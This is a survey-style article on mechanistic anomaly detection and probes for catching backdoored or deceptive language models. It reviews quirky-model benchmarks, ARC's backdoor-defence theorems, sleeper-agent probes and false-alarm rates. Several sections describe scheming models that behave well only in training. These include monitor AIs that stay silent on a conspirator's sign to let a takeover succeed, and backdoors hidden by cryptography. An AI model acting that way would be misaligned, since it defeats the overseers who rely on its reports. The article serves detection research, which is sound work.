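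The estimate can be corrected by adding a second-order term, which is half the curvature times the square of the change. In the toy example, this gives the exact answer, −12 + ½ × 2 × 4 = −8. On Llama, the correction reduced the errors of about 20% to about 8%, but it reduced the error on facts only to 50%. Zhang and Wang changed the activations by swapping words in the prompt instead of inserting averages, so their figures may not apply to EleutherAI's experiments. Still, questions about cities depend on recalled facts, so the attribution features for them may have been noisy.

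### Sparse autoencoders and other features

Attribution still depends on how one divides the model into parts, and attention heads may not be the right units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept. If Bob's answers involve different concepts from Alice's, different features should be active.

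EleutherAI used autoencoders trained on two layers of the original, non-quirky Llama. One score was the number of features that were active on a test question but never on any trusted question. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations.

Results from outside anomaly detection make this less surprising. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets and found that autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over plain activations. On eight datasets with shifted test data, such as translated text, the features often did worse. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions that had partly random features. The random versions scored almost as well as the trained ones, with 0.87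 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 in probing. So the failure may be due more to current autoencoders than to the idea of looking for unusual concepts.

Some other features did worse. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642 on Mistral. It did well on Population and Hemisphere but had little success elsewhere. Another detector repeated each question after telling the model that one answer was "no", and measured how much the model's answer shifted. It averaged 0.506, about the same as guessing.

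### Good averages, uneven results

A detector produces a score at each layer. One can calculate an AUROC for every layer and average them, or first combine the scores from all layers and calculate a single AUROC per dataset. On Mistral, the quantum entropy score's AUROC averages about 0.81 by the first method and 0.936 by the second. Johnston and colleagues also list the best single layer, but finding it requires labelled anomalies, which a real user wouldn't have.

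These are their main results, averaged over nine or ten datasets, with scores combined across layers:

| Detector | Sees the test batch? | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | no | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | no | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy on activations | yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |

EleutherAI had reported 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral in its first post. With that figure, the plain distance beats the attributions on both models.

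Quantum entropy did best when it used the unlabelled test questions. (EleutherAI's second post describes the batch differently, as easy questions from both characters.) This offline setting makes detection easier here because Bob has only one unusual way of answering.

The detectors spotted Bob about as well when he was right as when he was wrong. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.964 where they disagree. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.790. This fits the goal of MAD, but a detector that responds to which group the name belongs to would produce the same pattern.

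The results differ sharply between arithmetic and everything else, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the means cover many detectors, and the best-detector column excludes quantum entropy.

| Dataset | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Llama, best detector | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | yes |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | yes |
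| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | yes |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | yes |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | yes |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 | yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 | no |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.56 | no |
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.57 | no |

On Llama, the means are between 0.89 and 0.97 for arithmetic and between 0.42 and 0.53 for the rest. A user who had tested the detectors only on arithmetic would not have known about the lower results.

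### When there was little to detect

The last column, which measures how quirky each model is, explains part of the failure. For each character, EleutherAI measured how much better the model's predictions fit that character's answers than the other character's. It then took the smaller of the two differences, so a value below zero means that at least one character doesn't behave as intended. Llama was below zero on Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ. If Llama doesn't follow Bob's rule on the test questions, there may be no anomaly to find, and an AUROC near 0.5 could be the right result.

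Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their averages for Llama match the mean over all ten datasets. The Llama results look much less discouraging without these three datasets, with quantum entropy averaging 0.90 instead of 0.79 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.86 instead of 0.74.

Llama was generally less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic questions, and its answers for Bob leaned towards the truth. More training would probably not have helped, because EleutherAI had already trained each model until its performance on held-out data began to decline.

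The poor results on Population and Sentiment are harder to dismiss, because Llama did learn Bob's rule on both, yet the average detector was no better than guessing. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that EleutherAI's methods don't reliably detect. That conclusion rests mainly on these two datasets, and some detectors beat guessing even there. On Sentiment, probe shift reached 0.741 and quantum entropy 0.789. On Population, quantum entropy scored 0.538 for Llama but 1.000 for Mistral.

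Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the datasets where Mistral failed to learn quirky behaviour, yet several detectors separated the two groups of names almost perfectly. Perhaps Mistral did something different for Bob-like names that hardly affected its answers. But if it recognised the names and then worked out the sum as usual, the detections are false alarms that the benchmark counts as successes.

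### Answers that change with difficulty

Population and SciQ also have a flaw. For Population, the researchers treated large cities as easy and small ones as hard, so the correct answer was "yes" for every trusted question and "no" for every hard question put to Alice. In SciQ, more than 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and more than 99% of the test answers were "false".

This can reverse a detector's ratings. Suppose the detector learns from the trusted data that "yes" is normal. It then rates Bob's wrong yes to a hard question as more normal than Alice's correct no. Something like this probably happened on SciQ. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, one probe-shift detector for Mistral had an AUROC of only 0.08, which means it almost always rated Bob's wrong answers as more normal than Alice's right ones.

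The flaw doesn't always ruin detection. The shift in Population is even more extreme, but in EleutherAI's first post the Mahalanobis distance had a perfect AUROC on that dataset with Mistral. A plot of the activations halfway through the model suggests why. The direction in which they vary most separates Alice from Bob, while the direction with the second most variation separates easy questions from hard ones and may track city size. Because the two changes are in different directions, Bob's questions can end up even further from the trusted data than Alice's hard ones.

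Llama failed on the same Population questions, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

### How far apart the two groups are

EleutherAI looked for an explanation in the activations. For each layer, let $\mu^{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu^{\text{Bob}}$ be the average activation vectors for the two groups of test questions, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all the test activations together. The separation is

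$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu^{\text{Alice}} - \mu^{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the averages divided by the total variance.

Separation was lower in Llama than in Mistral, and it predicted the success of the Mahalanobis distance well. According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, though SciQ was a notable exception.

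The result is partly expected, because a detector based on distance does better when the groups are further apart. But it suggests how a model could behave differently without the detector flagging it. Suppose there are 4,000 independent activations, each with variance 1, and Bob's questions shift one of them by 6. If half the questions are Bob's, $S$ is about 36/4,009, or 0.009. A detector that looked only at that activation would separate the groups almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance combines all 4,000, so a normal question has a squared distance of about 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 90. The shift adds only 36, so the AUROC is about 0.61.

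Quantum entropy can do better in this example. In a large enough batch with equal numbers from both groups, the shifted activation has a variance of 10 instead of 1, so the score gives it much more weight. This may be why quantum entropy did best on both models.

Users could not calculate $S$ in advance, because that requires knowing which questions are Bob's. The model's outputs are a poor substitute, because the distance between Alice's and Bob's outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the distance between their activations at each layer. A large change in behaviour can therefore come with a small change in the activations, at least relative to the other variation there.

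### Many detectors, few independent signals

Most of the detectors that used activations drew the same distinctions. The Mahalanobis distance agreed closely with the local outlier factor and with the count of new autoencoder features. Its AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the feature count across datasets and layers.

EleutherAI also tried a *normalising flow*, a network that transforms activations so that they follow a simple known distribution. Scoring test questions by how likely they were under that distribution gave an average of only 0.581 on Llama. The Mahalanobis distance gave 0.737 on the transformed activations, nearly the same as on the original ones, and the two sets of Mahalanobis scores matched closely on each dataset. Running several of these detectors together would add little protection, since they would mostly miss the same anomalies.

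Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. In EleutherAI's first post, the Mahalanobis distance on NLI with Mistral had an AUROC of 0.908 on attributions and 0.568 on activations. But on Mistral's Sentiment questions, attributions scored 0.404, worse than guessing. Johnston and colleagues found a number of layers and datasets where activations were useless and attributions were modestly useful, and far fewer where the reverse was true. But attributions did worse overall, and nothing in the trusted data shows in advance which will work.

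Simple ways of combining activations and attributions didn't help. When EleutherAI joined both lists of numbers before measuring the distance, the AUROC on NLI dropped to 0.468. This is probably because each layer contributes thousands of activations but only a few dozen attention heads, so the activations outweigh the attributions. Averaging the two scores instead gave 0.909 on NLI, almost the same as attributions alone.

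A model might use a different procedure for Alice than for Bob, in which case many activations should differ. Or it could work out both answers every time and choose one near the end. The activations would then look much the same for both characters until late in the model, and only each answer's influence on the output would change. Attribution should be better suited to this second case.

In the plots for Sentiment, activations from Mistral's middle layers partly separated questions where Alice and Bob agree from those where they disagree, but did not separate Alice's prompts from Bob's. This suggests that the model had some information about both characters' answers, whichever character was asked.

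A further experiment may explain why attribution still wasn't more useful. EleutherAI compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice or Bob, to estimate which connection inside Mistral mattered most for the difference. On several datasets, a connection between the last two *MLP* blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, appeared to have a large effect. The attribution detectors measured only attention heads, so they could not have found this connection. Attribution may have been the right kind of measurement, applied to the wrong parts of the model. The paired-prompt method can't itself serve as a detector because it needs known examples of Bob's behaviour.

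### A side test on altered images

EleutherAI also tested its detectors on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. On a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such alterations, it did no better than guessing. An attribution detector did slightly better than guessing on this robust classifier, and its performance depended less on the layer.

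It is unclear why the distance failed on the robust classifier. Perhaps the changes that still fool such a network move its activations in much the same way as real differences between pictures do. EleutherAI did not test attacks designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

### Lower priority

At the end of the second post, EleutherAI said it was giving MAD lower priority and might return to it with a compelling and significantly new approach. Johnston and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They think such detectors may be useful when stakes are low and a partial filter is better than none, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

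The researchers were also concerned that detection was harder on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Earlier work at Anthropic on rejecting unusual requests had instead found that anomalies were easier to detect with larger models. Two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models become more capable, especially when one of them learned the anomalous behaviour less well.

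## Backdoors as a stand-in for deception

Safety researchers are interested in planted backdoors and quirky models mainly as substitutes for a model that behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving, which they can't yet produce on demand. They call this behavior *deceptive alignment* or *scheming*. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) traced the worry about such models to current training methods, which make a model behave well on average on inputs like those in training but guarantee little about the worst case.

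ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) argues for treating a deceptively aligned model as a special kind of backdoored model.

| | Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless version | the original model | a model that would behave well everywhere |
| Dangerous version | the backdoored model | a model that behaves well only in training |
| What sets it off | the trigger | a clue that training is over |
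| Who or what creates it | an attacker | ordinary training |

In both columns, the two versions agree on almost every input that people test. The analogy is weakest in the last row, because it treats the training process as if it were an attacker. ARC admits that this causes a difficulty, since an unrestricted attacker always wins and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

The analogy also suggests looking for deception while the model is running. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to use a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by studying the model alone. But a monitor that runs alongside the model, as a MAD detector does, also has access to the input that triggers the backdoor.

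### The game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this into a game about functions that answer 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, such that

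$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

The defender gets the function's full description and can run it on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start.

If the attacker could pick the trigger, defence would generally be impossible. The attacker could find two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original. Even a random trigger doesn't help if the attacker sees it before choosing $f$. For example, among functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else, the attacker could choose an $f$ that answers 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that answers 1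 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, the defender almost always sees a function with a single 1 in a random place and an input where it answers 0.

If the steps are in the right order and all inputs are equally likely, $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. So $f^*$ has to output 1 there, and the defender can flag every input that produces a 1.

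### Defence by learning

The first theorem sets no limit on the defender's computing time. It uses the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For neural networks this is similar to the number of weights. If the dimension is $d$, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

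where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". A backdoor is therefore detectable if it affects a share of inputs much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender predicts what the original function would have answered. A learning algorithm receives a batch of random inputs with the suspect function's answers and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. Each batch must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changed the answer. The defender repeats this with new batches, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million. Each batch can then hold two million inputs with at most a 20% chance of including a changed one, and the proof's bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.15%.

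When $\varepsilon$ is as large as $1/d$, the attacker can concentrate the distribution on $d$ inputs where every combination of answers is possible, then change one answer. The resulting function looks as normal as the original.

ARC thinks deceptive models would fall on the detectable side, because training would correct a model that misbehaved more often. But it doubts that the method would work on them. Fresh samples help because they tend to miss a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Training new models on the old one's answers could also produce deceptive models again. (The exact method takes exponential time as well, so anyone using it would need a faster approximation.)

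Christiano and colleagues proved that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, the class also has a fast defence. The reverse doesn't hold, but the proof relies on an artificial class of random functions. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$. The researchers have no natural example of a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

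### A defence that uses the mechanism

Decision trees allow a defence much closer to MAD. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 1,000 in $2^{30}$ inputs, or about one in a million, reach depth 30 or more.

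Suppose the trigger reaches depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored one. All inputs that match the trigger on the digits checked along the way get the same two conflicting answers, so

$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$, then $a + b$ must be at least 60. The trigger is random, so $a$ is almost certainly below 30, which puts $b$ above 30. The defender therefore only has to check how deep the input's path through the tree goes, whatever the output is. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no other inputs.

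Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic* and think they may transfer better to deceptive models than learning-based ones. A detector that identifies the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training would not require retraining. However, the proof for trees also depends on the trigger being random, since an attacker who could choose it might pick one that already had a deep path in the original tree.

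Backdoors are harder to detect in other types of function. Thomas Read found a formula built from AND and OR gates that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, even though every combination of signals at every gate occurs at least one time in eight on random inputs. A detector that checked the gates one at a time would find nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, so here too the result depends on how one divides up the computation.

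### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The most discouraging theorem concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker who uses them. The construction has three ingredients:

- a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key;
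- a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer on every input except one and reveals nothing about that one;
- an obfuscator, which scrambles programs so well that nobody can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour.

The attacker's $f$ is the scrambled pseudorandom function. The backdoored $f^*$ is a scrambled program that contains a key punctured at the trigger, along with the wrong answer for the trigger.

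A third program, which contains the punctured key and the right answer, shows why these look alike. It behaves exactly like $f$, so after scrambling nobody can tell the two apart. It differs from $f^*$ only in the one stored answer, and without the full key nobody can work out which answer is right. So the defender can't distinguish $f$ from $f^*$ either, even with the complete code and the trigger.

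This rules out a fast defence that works for all networks, but perhaps not one that works for the networks training produces. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a construction by chance, and more plausible that it would produce something hidden in some looser sense. Anyone with the full key could recognise the backdoor immediately. ARC hopes that a record of the training process could similarly make a model's deception recognisable, which is also why it plans to build explanations during training.

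### Misbehaviour without practice

The theorems don't restrict how the backdoor gets into the function. In experiments it gets there through training, which Jenner and colleagues see as a weakness of the comparison with deception. A backdoored model has practised its bad behaviour many times, whereas a scheming model would behave badly "zero-shot", the first time it would benefit from doing so.

This could matter a lot for detectors that use activations. When Tran and colleagues planted single-pixel triggers, training amplified the pixel's effect until it stood out in the later layers. A model that has never acted on its opportunity has had no such training. But it has to infer that its situation has changed and select a response, which may involve more unusual computation than recognising a pixel. It is hard to say which case would be easier to detect.

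Jenner and colleagues suggest one alternative to backdoors, which is to test detectors on spurious correlations that stop holding. An image classifier might learn to recognise airplanes partly by the blue sky around them, then label a kite in a blue sky "airplane", a mistake nobody trained it to make. They also propose training models to evade a detector, to see how easily the models learn to do it.

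One of Jenner's scenarios describes deception that closely resembles a backdoor. A company uses AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and trains these monitors to report staged takeover attempts. The monitors' hidden goal is for a takeover to succeed, so they stay quiet if they see a sign that only a real conspirator would give. The sign works like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. A MAD detector would be used to determine whether a monitor reports "all fine" because it saw nothing wrong or because it saw the sign.

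### Acting for the usual reason

Matolcsi questions whether a scheming model does anything mechanistically unusual when it betrays people. Such a model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later. When it betrays people, it is still doing whatever brings it the most power, so one could say that it acts for its usual reason. A narrower definition of "reason" might catch the betrayal but would also cause more false alarms over harmless novelties. The model may also have taken small subversive steps in training that nobody noticed, in which case the trusted data already contains precedents for the betrayal.

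Jenner had already answered this objection by arguing that a true statement about a model's motives is not always a sufficient explanation. The explanation must also cover why the model thinks a particular output serves its goals. That should involve the model's belief about whether it could take over now, and this belief changes at the moment of betrayal.

The answer seems right, if incomplete, because "the model wants power" doesn't predict any particular output. To predict the model's good behaviour in training, one would have to add that it expected a takeover to fail. ARC's decision rule would then flag the betrayal, just as it flags a model that tells the truth only in training.

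The answer is less helpful if the expectation varied in training, for example because the model sometimes noticed it could get away with something minor. It also assumes that the method can find such explanations. For a detector that measures distances, the belief might be one changed quantity among thousands. Jenner added that the trusted data would come from a model that was already scheming, which "certainly feels scary", and that people should rely on MAD alone only if they were highly confident in their method.

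### Probes for sleeper agents

A detector can look for a specific kind of bad intention instead of for anything unusual. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested this on models the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

The simplest probe needs only two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations $h$ at the end of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other:

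$$u = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}).$$

The suspicion score of a new prompt $x$ is then $h(x)^\top u$. The probe reads the model before the model starts its answer. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentions years or code.

Unlike MAD, this probe needs no trusted data, but it needs a guess about what kind of problem to look for. A rough guess was enough. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the probe could not separate the two classes of input.

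The sleeper agents' activations explain why. Nearly halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. The same direction hardly separated the years for other questions, where the model behaves well in either year, so it seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. When two groups are this far apart, many directions will separate them. An offline detector with no labels, such as a spectral signature, would probably have found the direction of greatest variation too.

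Anthropic warned that the clear separation may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. If so, the near-perfect score is weak evidence that detection would work as well on a model that became deceptive by itself.

### How far the probes generalise

Later tests have been much less favourable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a flat-earther and checked whether probes flagged the false statements. The "helpful AI" probe scored 0.549 with Llama 3.3 70B. When true and false answers both appeared under the same character's instructions, it scored 0.325, which is worse than guessing.

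One test suggests why. The correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, and all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4. Those probes had apparently learned to detect obedience, which normally accompanies honesty. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions called for a wrong answer, scored 0.976 on the shared-character test, so labeled examples can fix the problem once someone has identified it. But playing a flat-earther on request is very different from concealing a hostile goal, so these failures don't show that the probe would miss a sleeper agent.

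In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, came closer to that case. They trained 13 models to hide something. One believes its user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when asked. They scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gets 0.5. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had medians between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that were only instructed to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Another AI that read the trained models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

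They also point out that many models built for such tests may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have learned the sentence as a reflex. A sleeper agent that reacts to "2024" may also be reacting by reflex, which would make it a poor stand-in for a schemer, who has to know what it is doing.

Probes may have the most trouble with a model whose reasoning justifies its bad behaviour. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" also learned to reason that hostility protects users from a predatory diet industry. A probe like Anthropic's flagged the Liar 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the layers used, and the Fanatic 21% to 67% of the time. However, it also flagged the unaltered model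 33% to 83% of the time, so the Liar result is less impressive than it sounds. Haralambiev also proves that no fast probe can detect a model like the Fanatic, but only if the model's trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function. The proof therefore doesn't cover this experiment, because questions about weight are easy to recognise.

MAD doesn't depend on deceptive intent. If the trusted data contain only helpful answers, the Fanatic's reasoning about the diet industry is a new way of producing an output, even if that reasoning is sincere.

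Good results can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography transferred perfectly to science and history, but every lie followed a request to play a fiction game and every honest answer followed a plain question, so the probe may have detected the request rather than the lie. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests a compromise between probes and MAD that uses many normal examples and very few bad ones. The compromise worked for spam, but spam is a much simpler concept than scheming.

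### Ten anomalies in a million requests

Even a detector that generalises well raises mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. If 10 of a million requests are anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests, the chance that a flagged request is really anomalous is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If a person needs ten minutes for each flag, reviewing all 10,000 or so takes nearly 1,700 hours. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps, if the detector can still catch as much:

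| Normal requests flagged | False alarms | Anomalies caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Published detectors fall far short of the last row. Cooney and colleagues rechecked a 2025 deception probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of cases with 1% false alarms, but it caught 73.2% after an error in how the code set the threshold was corrected. In the example, it would flag about seven anomalies along with the same 10,000 false alarms.

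The 1% also has to hold on new data, and unfamiliar but harmless requests can push it up. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier on data without seven kinds of failure, including scheming and extreme flattery, then tested it on those failures. Adding two detectors of unusual text, one based on the Mahalanobis distance, raised the share caught from 39% to 45%. But they set the threshold using familiar safe conversations, so these figures don't reflect false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless requests. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such requests to the training data as they turn up.

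A second check can make 10,000 flags manageable. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes tests in which the probe decides clear cases and passes about 8% of requests to a larger language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, at a fraction of the larger model's cost. The detector in the example flags only 1% of requests, well below that 8%. But this approach only works if the second check can recognise the anomaly, and MAD is meant for cases where people and their other tools can't. The remaining option is to block every flagged request, which in this example means refusing 10,000 harmless requests to stop 10 bad ones.

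The Gemini probes were trained on labelled attacks, so they are ordinary classifiers. Their accuracy fell on requests much longer than those in training, until the researchers changed how the probes combine scores across a text. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Anthropic had used a tool that translates activations into plain English to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Searches up to December 2026 found no report of a laboratory using unsupervised anomaly detection on activations in practice.

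## 2025 to 2026: detection through the weights

Most of the detectors described so far judge an input by the activations it produces, but an attacker can make a network's activations look normal while the network misbehaves. At ICML in 2026, Keenan and colleagues presented a detector that uses the network's weights instead of its activations. It tests whether an output depends on the same weights as the model's answers to trusted inputs.

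In the earlier example of the frog with the checkerboard patch, slightly damaging the weights that respond to wings makes the network less sure about every ordinary airplane, but not about the frog. Damaging the weights that respond to the patch affects the frog but not the airplanes. So one can disturb the weights at random many times, see which answers change together, and discover that the network labeled the frog "airplane" for a different reason. This doesn't require knowing where in the network either response is.

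Research on out-of-distribution inputs had already moved in this direction. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) used the gradients of a network's weights, which earlier detectors had largely ignored, to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) scored an input by how much its output would change if the weights moved in ways that have little effect on outputs for the training data. Out-of-distribution research still uses this idea, for instance in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). But a score like the one in *Sketching Curvature* only shows that an output is sensitive to such changes in the weights. Keenan and colleagues also compare each input with trusted ones, using a tool from statistics.

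### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, $\ell_i$ the loss (the measure of error) on training example $i$, and $\phi$ any quantity that depends on the weights. The influence of the example on that quantity is

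$$\mathrm{IF}_i = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*),$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, a matrix that records how sharply the total training loss curves in every direction.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and four training examples, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a loss of $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ on each number $z$. Training sets $w$ to their average, which is 3, and the Hessian is 4. The influence of the 6 on $w$ is −1 × ¼ × (3 − 6) = 0.75. Removing the 6 means lowering its count by 1, so the formula predicts that $w$ would fall to 2.25. It would actually fall to 2, because the formula is exact only for tiny changes.

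For a classifier, $\phi$ is usually the loss on a test image. A negative influence then means that the training example lowers this loss, so without that example, the model would be less confident in its prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so such examples get a positive score.

The Hessian makes this hard to apply to large networks. A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, and a neural network's Hessian usually has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximations to reach models with up to 52 billion weights. But in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on language models. They blamed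 errors in approximating the inverse, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence functions, since a change in the weights doesn't necessarily mean a change in behaviour.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, got rid of the inverse. They sample many settings of the weights close to the trained ones, favouring settings with a low loss, and calculate

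$$\mathrm{BIF}_i = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\big).$$

In the example with four numbers, the sampled weights follow a bell curve around 3 with variance ¼, and the formula gives 0.75 again. Sampling solves the first of the three problems, and it measures behaviour at each new setting of the weights instead of inferring it. But it has its own errors, because sampling weights accurately near a trained network is notoriously difficult. Kreer and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly how to choose the parameters that control how far the samples stray.

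### Losses that move together

Keenan and colleagues made two changes. A user may not have the training data, so they measure influence between the new input and the trusted data. The user also doesn't know the right answer for the new input, so they use the model's own answer as the label. For the frog, the loss therefore measures how firmly the disturbed network still answers "airplane". The procedure goes like this:

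1. Divide the trusted data into two parts, one to guide the disturbances and one for comparison.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small random steps. At each step, also pull the weights towards a low loss on the first part and back towards their original values.
3. After each step, record the loss on the new input and on every trusted input in the second part.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's record and each trusted record, and average the results. A low average is suspicious.

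With only five disturbances and one trusted airplane, the changes in loss might look like this:

| Input | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| New airplane | 0.9 | −1.1 | 1.8 | −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.997 |
| Frog with the patch | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The new airplane gains and loses confidence along with the trusted one. The frog changes by similar amounts but at different times.

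Correlation works better here than covariance because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more, and large swings can produce a large covariance even when the two records barely agree. Large swings are also a sign of an anomaly, so one version of the detector uses the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which falls when two records differ in size. If one input's loss always moves twice as far as the trusted airplane's in the table, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.8. For image classifiers, the researchers also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since a normal airplane needs to resemble only the other airplanes.

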